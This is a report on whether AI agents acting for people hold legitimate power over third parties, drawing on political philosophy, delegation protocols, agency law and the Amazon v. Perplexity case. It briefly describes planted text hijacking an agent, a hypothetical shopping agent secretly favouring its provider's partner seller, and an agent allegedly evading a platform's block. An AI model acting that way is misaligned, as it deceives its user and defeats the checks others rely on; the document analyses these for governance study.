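# Legitimate and merely authorized power in AI agents that act for people

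## What it means for an AI agent to hold power over others

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out tasks through tools and accounts, choosing many of the steps itself. Agents built on large language models edit software, fill in forms, send messages and change bookings for the people and companies that run them. Whoever sets an agent to work gives it permission to act, perhaps through a login, a budget and a list of allowed actions. The agent's actions often affect other people, who gave no permission and may not know an agent is involved. Whether one person's permission can justify power over someone else is a question of legitimacy, an idea political philosophers developed mainly for the state. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, apply it to automated decisions. They ask why some people should be allowed to hold power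 over others when all are supposed to be free and equal.

### Agents, principals and third parties

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of agents published between 1995 and 2024 and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without step-by-step direction. Their scale for it has six levels, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that works with no oversight. A system at an intermediate level does most of a job alone but still needs a person for the critical decisions.

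Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. It depends as much on what the agent is connected to as on the model. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades has much less efficacy than one that can execute them, even if both run the same software.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of agents that operate inside their users' online accounts, treats the agent's authority as derivative: the agent acts for the account holder, within their permission, and gains no right of entry of its own. A *third party* is someone affected by the agent's actions who is neither its principal nor its provider, the company that supplies it.

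Developers draw a similar line. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Other people's interests count, but their instructions do not bind the model. If Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. (The company also lists itself among Claude's principals. Here provider and principal are separate roles, though one company can fill both.)

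An AI agent acting for one person can affect third parties. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the examples of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel and a workplace agent that sends a message in an employee's name. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly showed the agents' use of tools, and one clearly showed a way for someone to contest what an agent had done. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a product may have a complaints procedure that its documentation leaves out, so the counts measure what builders and researchers describe in public rather than what exists.

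### Ana's letting agent

One invented case is enough to test the arguments. Ana, who owns 40 flats, authorizes an AI agent to advertise them, screen applicants, set rents and refuse renewals. Ben applies for a flat and the agent refuses him. Ana's instructions are lawful, and the agent follows them.

The first three of those tasks have close counterparts in the housing market. *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined advertising platforms, tenant screening tools and rent-setting software. Screening tools combine an applicant's credit, criminal, employment and eviction history. Some then use machine learning to predict how reliable a tenant the applicant will be, and give the owner a score or a recommendation. Between January 2019 and September 2022, the federal consumer finance regulator received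 about 26,700 complaints related to screening, about 17,200 of them concerning inaccurate information. The complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many reports were right. GAO noted that even when the data are sound, applicants may struggle to understand the basis of an algorithm's decision and owners may struggle to explain it. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) raised the same worry about Australia, where a lack of transparency leaves renters unable to challenge decisions or correct errors.

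The tools that GAO described mostly advise an owner, who then decides, whereas Ana's agent both decides and acts. Practice has started to move toward agents like Ana's. Jensen (2026), in *Some landlords are using AI to screen rental applications*, reported that some New York landlords use AI to automate a review that a human leasing agent used to do.

### Power

"Power" can mean the ability to get things done or a relation between people. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, calls these "power to" and "power over". An agent increases Ana's power to manage property, since she can now run 40 flats with little help, but Ben is concerned about power over people.

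Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power over others as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Lazar's later chapter illustrates these three routes with an invented example in which Alice wants Bob to hand over his firm's secrets. If she breaks his arm, she changes his prospects. If she threatens to have it broken unless he talks, she removes his option of staying silent unharmed. She might also influence his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society.

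Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect the interests of others. They credit Lazar's work for the idea, but the two definitions differ on some cases. If two rival landlords can each hurt the other by cutting rents, both have power under Stone and Mittelstadt's definition, because each decides alone and each decision damages the other's interests. Neither does under Lazar's, because either landlord can respond in kind. Software that alters what someone believes, but leaves that person no better or worse off, has power under Lazar's definition. It has power under Stone and Mittelstadt's only if having undistorted beliefs is itself an interest.

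The refusal of Ben's application seems to meet both definitions. Ana's side decides alone, the decision affects where he can live, and he has no comparable control over her. An economist might object that applicants can also turn landlords down, and that an empty flat earns nothing. This objection has some force in a town with many vacancies. But where flats are scarce, Ana loses a few days' rent by refusing Ben, while he may lose a home within reach of his job. How one-way the control is depends on the alternatives each of them has. Lazar's definition captures this, and this report uses "power" in Lazar's sense from here on.

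Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one holder can affect). A refusal can matter a great deal to Ben, so the degree of the agent's power may be high. The scope is narrow, because the agent has no say over his work or friendships. The concentration is modest, because the agent's power covers 40 flats.

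Lazar's test for who holds the power is effective control. A system that only applies rules its owner wrote is a tool, and the owner holds the power. If a system can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control, then it very likely holds power itself, even if it is not conscious or morally responsible. So if Ana's agent merely rejects everyone below an income she has fixed, Ana holds power over Ben. If the agent has learned its own way of ranking applicants, and works through them faster than she could review them, the test begins to suggest that the agent holds power itself. But Ana can still switch the agent off whenever she likes, even though she cannot follow its individual choices, and Lazar does not settle which of those facts should decide whether her control is "effective".

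Some of the power may belong to the agent's supplier. Stone and Mittelstadt count the firms and specialists who design a system among those who exercise power through it. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk for American courts. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. The supplier of Ana's agent may likewise have decided, before Ben applied, what counts as a promising tenant.

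### Who, how and for what

Power needs a justification even when its holder means well. Lazar gives three reasons for a presumption against it. Power can interfere with individual freedom. It disturbs social equality by setting some people above others, however kindly those with power behave. It can also undermine collective self-determination by preventing a community from deciding the terms of its shared life. These objections still apply even if a good result outweighs them.

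An answer has to address three questions. The first is who holds the power and what entitles that person to it. Stone and Mittelstadt ask, for example, why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may set someone's bail conditions. The second is how the holder uses the power, including whether they use it consistently and openly and whether the people affected can contest the decision. The third is what ends the holder uses it for.

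Some philosophers think that good answers to "how" and "what" make the "who" question unnecessary, or nearly so. On their view, the right to power comes from using it well. Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the best-known related view. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that even if you would manage a friend's finances far better than the friend does, with perfect care and for the friend's own good, you are not entitled to take them over. The example is persuasive, but partly because the money belongs to the friend. In Ana's case, the flats belong to the person with the power, and somebody has to choose among the applicants. The finances example shows that competence alone does not give someone a right to decide, but it does not establish what does.

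Different authors use "legitimacy" to mean different things. Lazar calls the right to exercise power "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for exercising power in accordance with the constraints on it. Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" for the right itself. A usurper who followed every procedure would therefore exercise power legitimately in Lazar's sense but have no legitimacy in Stone and Mittelstadt's.

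From this point, *legitimacy* means the moral standing of power that its holder is entitled to have and exercises within proper limits. The purposes a power serves don't affect its legitimacy unless those limits restrict them. *Practical authority* is the right to issue directives that others have a duty to follow, and a person may hold legitimate power without it.

### Four judgments about one act

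People often reason from "Ana authorized it" to "it was all right" and then to "Ben has to accept it", which involves four separate judgments.

The agent's act is *authorized* if Ana gave the agent permission to perform it. Usually a computer system also records the permission, for example as a credential with a defined scope. Authorization is a fact about Ana and her agent, so one can establish it without knowing that Ben exists.

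The act is *legitimate* if it exercises, within proper limits, a power that its holder is entitled to have. Any judgment of legitimacy must consider Ben, because Ana or her agent exercises the power over him.

Whether an act is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is *permissible all things considered*. Apartheid South Africa had laws against murder, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the regime was right to enforce them although it had no legitimate claim to rule. Preventing murder was sufficient reason to enforce the laws, but the objection to who enforced them remained. Lazar agrees that a sufficiently important end can override the lack of authority, but ordinarily requires all three conditions: a justified end, a proper manner and a rightful holder. Legitimacy also does not guarantee a good result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*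 (2010), John Rawls held that political institutions can be legitimate and still unjust.

The *duty to obey* comes last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes being justified in issuing and enforcing directives from having the power to impose duties by issuing them. It also distinguishes a duty to obey from a duty not to interfere. Foreign governments, for example, should not meddle in the affairs of a legitimate state, but they need not follow its laws. Ben is in a similar position. The agent's refusal gives him no instructions, and at most he could have a duty not to move in anyway. A tenant who must leave by the end of the month because the agent refused to renew the lease faces something much closer to a command.

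### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in another sense. The sociologist Max Weber held that systems of authority rest on their subjects' belief that they are legitimate. He traced that belief to three sources: tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the system. On this account, a regime is legitimate to the extent that its subjects believe it is. Some writing about AI also uses the word this way. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), recognition depends on whether governance *appears* reasoned, authored and answerable. In this report, *perceived legitimacy* refers to legitimacy in Weber's sense, which is the belief, true or false, that a power is legitimate.

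People can be wrong to believe that an institution's power is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt point to Volkswagen and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead people more than most institutions do, partly because of what they call embeddedness. The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less readily people re-examine its claim to power. An applicant who has filled in the same online form for a dozen flats stops wondering who wrote it. Automation also seems objective, and very large datasets can add to that impression. Finally, much of the software is proprietary, so outsiders can't check their impressions against the facts. Stone and Mittelstadt take these points from earlier research on institutions and technology, and don't measure how often the public is wrong. The points are still enough to show that a survey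 of opinion can't replace an argument for legitimacy. If Ben assumes there was a good reason for the computer's decision, his assumption is evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. Organisations need public support to keep operating, so losing it can force them to change. Stone and Mittelstadt cite the campaigns against Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour. Some theorists also don't separate belief from justification so sharply. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argued that a power relationship is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people in it. On Beetham's view, Ben's convictions about fair dealing would count towards legitimacy, but his failure to complain would not.

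## What technical and legal authorization establish

Engineers have built login and permission protocols that let websites confirm that Ana's agent acts for her. Long before that, courts had worked out in the law of agency who is responsible for a representative's actions. Both sets of rules mainly serve Ana and the people she does business with, and they offer much less to someone her agent turns away.

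### How an agent gets its credentials

On the web, an agent's *technical authorization* (the record of what it may do) often relies on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a person give one online service access to their account at another. For example, a traveller might let a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline, and the service keeps that access after the traveller logs off. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a way to confirm who the person is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending both to AI agents, so that a service could verify that it is dealing with an AI agent and check whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

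For Ana and a property listings site, the procedure would go like this:

1. Ana signs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that confirms to other sites who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The registration can include a unique identifier and the agent's known limitations.
3. She issues a delegation token, a digitally signed record that authorizes this agent to act for her. It refers to her identity record and the agent's. It can also set a scope (the operations she permits), an expiry date and a way to check whether she has withdrawn permission.
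4. The agent presents the token when it tries to post an advertisement or open an application.
5. The site checks the signatures and identity records, and then whether the token is still in force and covers the operation. If everything is in order, the agent may proceed.

In defining an agent's scope, South and colleagues distinguish the resources it may use from the tasks it may carry out. Tasks are harder to specify. Ana can easily give her agent access to applicants' files and keep it out of her bank account, because ordinary software can enforce a list of files and accounts. No list of operations captures a task like "find reliable tenants." A plain-language instruction comes closer, but the agent may misread it, or an attacker may plant text that changes what the agent does. South and colleagues therefore build on resource limits. They propose that a language model translate the user's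 wishes into formal rules for the user to review. They concede that users can miss errors in the translation, and that people who see too many permission requests start approving them unread.

This strictly limits what the agent can access but only loosely limits how it makes decisions. Any complaint Ben has would be about how the agent made its decision. A token that lets the agent open his application and send him a reply permits an arbitrary refusal as well as a careful one.

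### Passing the task to another agent

Suppose Ana's agent hands the background checks to a screening agent run by another company. South and colleagues describe a similar handover, in which a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes along the user's limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with a formal version of those limits, which allows read-only access to the amount and vendor columns of one year's transactions. The user or the first agent approves that version, and the system logs it.

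*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same protocol, bars delegators from passing on more permission than they hold and requires them to explicitly authorize each handover. Systems must also validate the entire chain. At the second step, though, Ana's agent is the delegator, so the chain can meet these requirements without Ana knowing that the screening agent exists.

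According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one client to one server. Developers who use it unmodified for agents tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token, which hides the difference between user and agent, or to give the agent a broad, long-lasting key. When authority passes through a chain of agents, no production-ready standard lets every service involved trace it back to the person who first granted it.

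Better standards could fix that, but they would still only guarantee that no sub-agent gets more power than Ana granted. They would not establish whether Ana had the right to grant it.

### What a valid token proves

A valid token is good evidence that someone in control of Ana's account allowed this agent to perform specific operations until a set date. That person may not be Ana, since a thief with her login could also issue a token. The token also doesn't show that the agent is currently doing what Ana wants. If an attacker tricks the agent, it keeps its credentials, although their scope limits the damage it can do.

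An *entitlement* is a moral or legal right to do something, and a person can have an entitlement without a credential, or a credential without an entitlement. If Ana sold a flat last month and forgot to remove it from her account, her agent can still advertise it, but she has no right to let it. If her token expires overnight, she still has the right to choose tenants for her other 39 flats. Even when Ana has a right to do something, it may not oblige a website to admit her agent, which is the issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent.

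*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorization, but not who bears legal responsibility for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Blycha and colleagues propose their own registration system to fill this gap, so they have a reason to stress it, but readers can confirm it by checking what a delegation token contains.

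More documents could close part of the gap. A land registry could issue a signed credential stating that Ana owns a particular flat, and the listings site could check that too. No such document would resolve Ben's complaint, because authorization is between Ana and her agent. Engineers could add a step that requires Ben's signature, but that would record his consent, which is separate from Ana's authorization.

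### Authority in the law of agency

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as lawyers, brokers and company officers. Its standard American summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

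An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action taken (Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*). Actual authority includes *implied* authority to do what the principal never spelled out but the task reasonably requires.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of telling your agent to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. You don't name a carrier. The agent finds that UPS charges $95 and the US Postal Service $75, and it chooses UPS because of recent problems with the mail. Although there was a cheaper option, the choice is reasonable and so probably within the agent's implied authority. If the agent spends $150 instead, it has exceeded your stated limit and may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

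A token with a spending cap would have blocked the $150 payment, but it could not have separated a sensible $95 payment from a wasteful one. The legal test is meant to make that kind of distinction, though it is harder to apply when the principal states no limit. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. "Get the best price" is a plausible implied instruction for groceries, but just after an outbreak of bird flu it is hard to say whether an agent should pay a high price or come back without eggs.

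An agent with *apparent authority* can commit its principal to a deal without permission, because this authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If a company gives someone the title of vice president and matching business cards, a supplier may reasonably rely on that person's signature on a large order. The order can then bind the company even if the company had privately forbidden it.

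A similar issue arose when Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. South and colleagues, who discuss the case, think that verifiable tokens would reduce the need for apparent authority, because outsiders could check what an agent may do instead of relying on appearances. That would help a supplier with its own software, but it might not help Ben. Apparent authority spares him from investigating an agent that reasonably appears to act for Ana, and he would lose some of that protection if courts came to expect him to inspect the agent's token.

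### What agents owe their principals

An agent owes its principal obedience, care and loyalty. Obedience means following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given. Care means doing the work with reasonable competence and diligence. Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists what loyalty forbids: profiting personally from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's ends.

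Agents need to be loyal because instructions are never complete and the principal usually knows less than the agent. An employer can't be sure how capable a job applicant is or, after hiring them, how well they did the work. Kolt expects the same difficulty with AI agents, and expects their speed and scale to make monitoring even harder.

Kolt's example of an incomplete instruction is "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" from an investment of $100,000. The user has not said which platform to use, whom to sell to or how to market the goods, so the agent has to decide. The Restatement requires an agent in this position to reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. Kolt concludes that authority is a continuing process of interpretation, and suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often.

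Under the same approach, the Restatement normally lets an agent appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. Ana's agent might therefore pass a correctly narrowed token to the screening agent and still lack legal authority to involve that agent.

All of these rules use the principal's wishes as the standard. Suppose Ana asks her agent to find reliable tenants, and it rejects Ben because he spent a year out of work nursing a parent. The agent's authority to do this depends on whether it could reasonably think Ana would want it. If she would, and no law forbids it, the agent has done its job, whatever Ben thinks of the criterion.

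### Wrongs that a principal cannot authorize

Authority settles many questions between principal and agent, but far fewer between the agent and an outsider whom the agent has wronged. Business Law Today explains that under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud) is liable to the person harmed, even if the agent was acting for someone else or the principal is liable too. For example, someone who drives carelessly on company business and causes an accident is personally liable to the person injured.

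Following orders is no defence either. According to an open textbook from Saylor Academy, an agent who commits a tort at the principal's direction is still liable for it. If the principal has paid damages, the agent has to reimburse them only if the tort was unauthorized. Authorization therefore affects who finally pays, but not whether the injured person has a claim.

Someone harmed by an agent can often sue the principal as well. Employers are liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, and any principal is liable for negligently choosing, training or supervising an agent. Open Casebook gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a driver it knows drives blindfolded.

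Under the law, therefore, Ana's authorization does not make a wrong against Ben acceptable. But section 7.01 applies only when there is a tort, and turning down an applicant is not normally one. Ben would have a claim if the refusal were unlawful discrimination. If Ana could lawfully have refused him herself for the same reason, the section gives him no new claim. It preserves claims that exist on other grounds, and it was not written to decide whether Ana's power over Ben is legitimate.

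### Loyalty and the missing third party

Riedl and Desai compared the legal idea of an agent with the one in computer science. They found that both fields have serious methods for dealing with incomplete instructions, but computer science has developed too little theory about loyalty and third parties, which are central to agency law. The standard computer science model contains an agent and whoever sets its objective, while agency law also includes the people the agent deals with.

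Their example of disloyalty is a shopping agent that must find an item for under $500. It finds one seller at $425 and another at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price. The agent seems to have done well by the usual standards of AI training, which are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty. Companies can easily build in this disloyalty because they routinely give a model hidden instructions, which generally take priority over the user's.

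Riedl and Desai focus on disclosure when they discuss third parties. If an agent reveals whom it represents, the resulting contract is between the third party and the principal, but if it conceals that it has a principal at all, the third party can hold the agent itself to the deal. Restaurants already have trouble with bots that reserve tables to resell them, because the restaurants can't tell which bookings come from real customers. Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure as part of honesty when training agents.

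Disclosure would help Ben too, since he would at least know whom to write to. But the more loyal the agent is to Ana, the less reason it has to give an applicant like Ben the benefit of the doubt. Riedl and Desai propose that AI agents be loyal to their principals except where that would break the law, so the law would be Ben's only protection.

Kolt thinks that is too narrow. An agent devoted to one user may harm others, for instance by charging some customers unfairly high prices, so Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests but leaves open whose interests those should be. Agency law has rules for an agent with several principals, but they cover people who appointed the agent, and Ben did not appoint Ana's. If Ana's agent began to trade off her interests against his, we would have to ask who had authorized it to do that.

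### Software is not a legal person

A more basic problem with applying agency law here is that, under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. The Restatement treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It qualifies this with "at present", and Kolt reports that legal scholars are divided. Still, agency law assumes an agent who agreed to take the job, can be sued, and would rather not be, and software meets none of these conditions.

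A human letting agent who defrauded Ben would personally owe him damages. If Ana's software deceives him, he has to seek damages from Ana or the companies that built and supplied it. Blycha and colleagues note that it is an open legal question whether those who deploy agents should be liable even without fault.

Ben might not be better off if courts treated the software as an agent. Principals are not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, points out. Ana could say that her agent had exceeded its instructions, and Ben could then sue only a program with no money. That excuse is harder to make while the software legally counts as her tool. Legislators can also protect people who deal with software without calling it an agent. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49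 American states have adopted. It can give relief to someone who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system that offers no reasonable way to correct it.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, accept that the rules for human agents don't transfer directly. They use agency law to identify harms, then look for engineering that avoids them. Many online services already require an account, a valid means of payment and a permitted type of request, and these checks can stop an absurd purchase whatever led the agent to attempt it. The checks work well against agents that exceed their authority, but they would not stop Ana's agent from refusing Ben, because Ana authorized it to refuse applicants.

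## Whether an agent inherits its principal's right to act

Ana could lawfully have turned Ben down herself, so it seems that she may also have software turn him down for her. Landlords have used letting agents for a long time, and nobody expects a letting agent to prove a right to the building apart from the owner's. If AI agents are in the same position, Ana's authorization does a good deal more than show whom the agent works for. The reasoning goes like this:

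1. The principal is entitled to do something.
2. A delegate who does it for the principal exercises the principal's entitlement and needs none of its own.
3. So the delegate's act is as legitimate as the principal's own act would have been.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, including Lazar and Kolt, 2026) discusses websites that shut out AI agents. It argues that people who act through an authorized delegate are still exercising their own entitlement, so the delegate isn't claiming a new one. The paper doesn't claim that whatever the agent then does to outsiders is legitimate, but anyone who reasons from "Ana authorized it" to "it was all right" needs a claim like that.

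Some writers compare an agent to a relative who makes treatment decisions as surrogate for a patient too ill to decide. The relative gains no right over the patient's body, and a hospital that ignored the relative would be obstructing the patient. The same writers also compare an agent to a web browser. A site shouldn't require you to use a particular browser, and an agent, on this view, is another piece of software you have chosen for reaching the site.

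Sites may stop you lending your account to a friend, but Pattison and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify stopping you lending it to an AI agent. The friend might get something they would otherwise have paid for, whereas the agent has no use for the content itself and would never have been a customer.

The surrogate analogy is weaker than it seems, because a patient without a surrogate has no say at all, while Ana would lose no right without her agent. She would have to read the applications herself, which is a lot of work for someone with 40 flats.

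### Conditions on the inheritance

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles. *Delegation* means that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The agent must stay within the scope its user authorized, pursue the user's purposes and respect the limits that would bind the user.

For transparency, sites should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people they act for. If a person could have visited the site anonymously, the agent only needs to show that someone has authorized it.

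Under *proportional restriction*, a site may restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk that it can show from past incidents or safety tests. The restriction must reduce the risk, it must be the mildest measure that does so, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. Fraud, server costs, the privacy of third parties and the character of a place meant for humans, such as a support group, can all justify a restriction. A site cannot restrict agents to protect its competitive position, and Pattison and colleagues doubt that it can do so to protect its advertising revenue.

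Site owners object that the servers belong to them, and American antitrust law imposes no general duty to help competitors. Pattison and colleagues concede the legal point and want legislators to change the law. They add that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also come between a site and its visitor.

The condition about limits matters most for Ana's case. If a courier speeds while delivering a parcel for you, the drive is less legitimate than yours would have been at the legal speed, even though you were entitled to have the parcel delivered and the courier was entitled to deliver it. A delegate can receive an entitlement and still ignore the limits on its use, so the strongest version of the argument also needs the premise that the agent keeps within every limit that binds its principal.

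### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American lawsuit has tested whether a delegate needs permission of its own. In 2025, the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user on sites such as Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

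Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. The companies disagreed mainly about identification. Browsers send websites a short piece of text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so allow Amazon to block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string. In a cease-and-desist letter that October, Amazon (2025) also objected that Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them worse service, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

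Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The federal act applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in force while the case continues. Chesney, who had indicated that the decision was close, found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and told the company to destroy the data it obtained there, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported.

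Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' friends within Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. A platform could therefore revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). If the rule covers them, the inheritance argument fails on the web, because an agent needs its own permission,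 which the platform can withhold.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect. A three-judge panel lifted it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on the meaning of "access". Accessing a computer means entering it, and the act refers to "whoever" does so, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so either the customer or Perplexity must have entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, since everything passed through the browser on the customer's machine. The panel concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

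Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't navigate a shop on its own, and that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant when the Assistant navigates one. The panel found no perfect precedent for either side. It didn't overrule *Power Ventures*, in which the court assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook and considered only whether that access was authorized.

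The act is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve its ambiguities against liability. Smith pointed out that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

Smith stressed that the panel had assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success on the evidence so far. On different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's computers. The panel did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

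Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software industry association supported the petition, complaining that the decision left unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

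Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that weekend it had begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Muse users who tried to shop saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was breaching Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed".

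The move to contract law makes the dispute about the principal's rights rather than the delegate's. If customers have promised not to bring an agent, they have no right to agent access to pass on. Pattison and colleagues would answer that Amazon shouldn't be free to impose such a term unless it can point to a concrete harm. Perplexity would also fall short of their transparency principle, because the Assistant did not identify itself.

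### Whose errand the agent runs

The August ruling depends on the Assistant working through the customer's own computer. Other agents run on their providers' machines. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If two customers asked the two agents to make the same purchase, a court might therefore attribute the access to the customer in one case and to the provider in the other.

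Wu (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that when an agent is carrying out its user's task, courts should presume that the provider inherits the user's authorization, wherever the software runs. A site could rebut the presumption by identifying a specific instance of access that served the provider's own purposes.

Wu draws partly on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, which department policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that the sergeant had not exceeded authorized access, because the policy restricted the purpose of the search and not the sergeant's entry to the database. In Wu's view, a site that admits a customer but objects to the customer's agent likewise restricts only how the customer uses a right of entry. A presumption would also give people fair warning. Without one, whether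 a purchase was a federal crime could depend on which computer ran the software, which the customer cannot see.

The exception rests on the limits of authority and the duty of loyalty in agency law. A provider that used a customer's login to collect data for its own projects would no longer be acting for the customer. Based on the evidence in the case, Wu thinks Perplexity was still acting for its customers. Even disguising the Assistant, if Perplexity did so, would only have let it keep shopping for them.

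Wu's test has trouble with errands that serve two parties at once. Riedl and Desai's disloyal shopping agent made the purchase its user had asked for, but favoured a more expensive seller because of its provider's deal. The choice of seller served the provider, yet no single visit to the seller's site went beyond what the purchase required, so an agent could probably pass Wu's test while cheating its user in this way.

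The test protects Ben in one situation, when the supplier of Ana's agent keeps his application to improve the tenant rankings it sells to other landlords. The supplier would then be using Ana's access for its own business. But if the agent refuses him just as Ana would like, it passes the test because it is acting faithfully for her.

### Why a ruling on access does not settle legitimacy

Wu and the panel were interpreting a law that protects computer owners from intruders, and Ben does not own any of the computers involved. If the site where Ana lists her flats welcomed agents, no one would have entered a computer without permission, but Ben's complaint about the refusal would be no stronger or weaker. Moving the agent from Ana's laptop to its supplier's servers would not affect his complaint either, although under the August ruling the move could change who had accessed the site.

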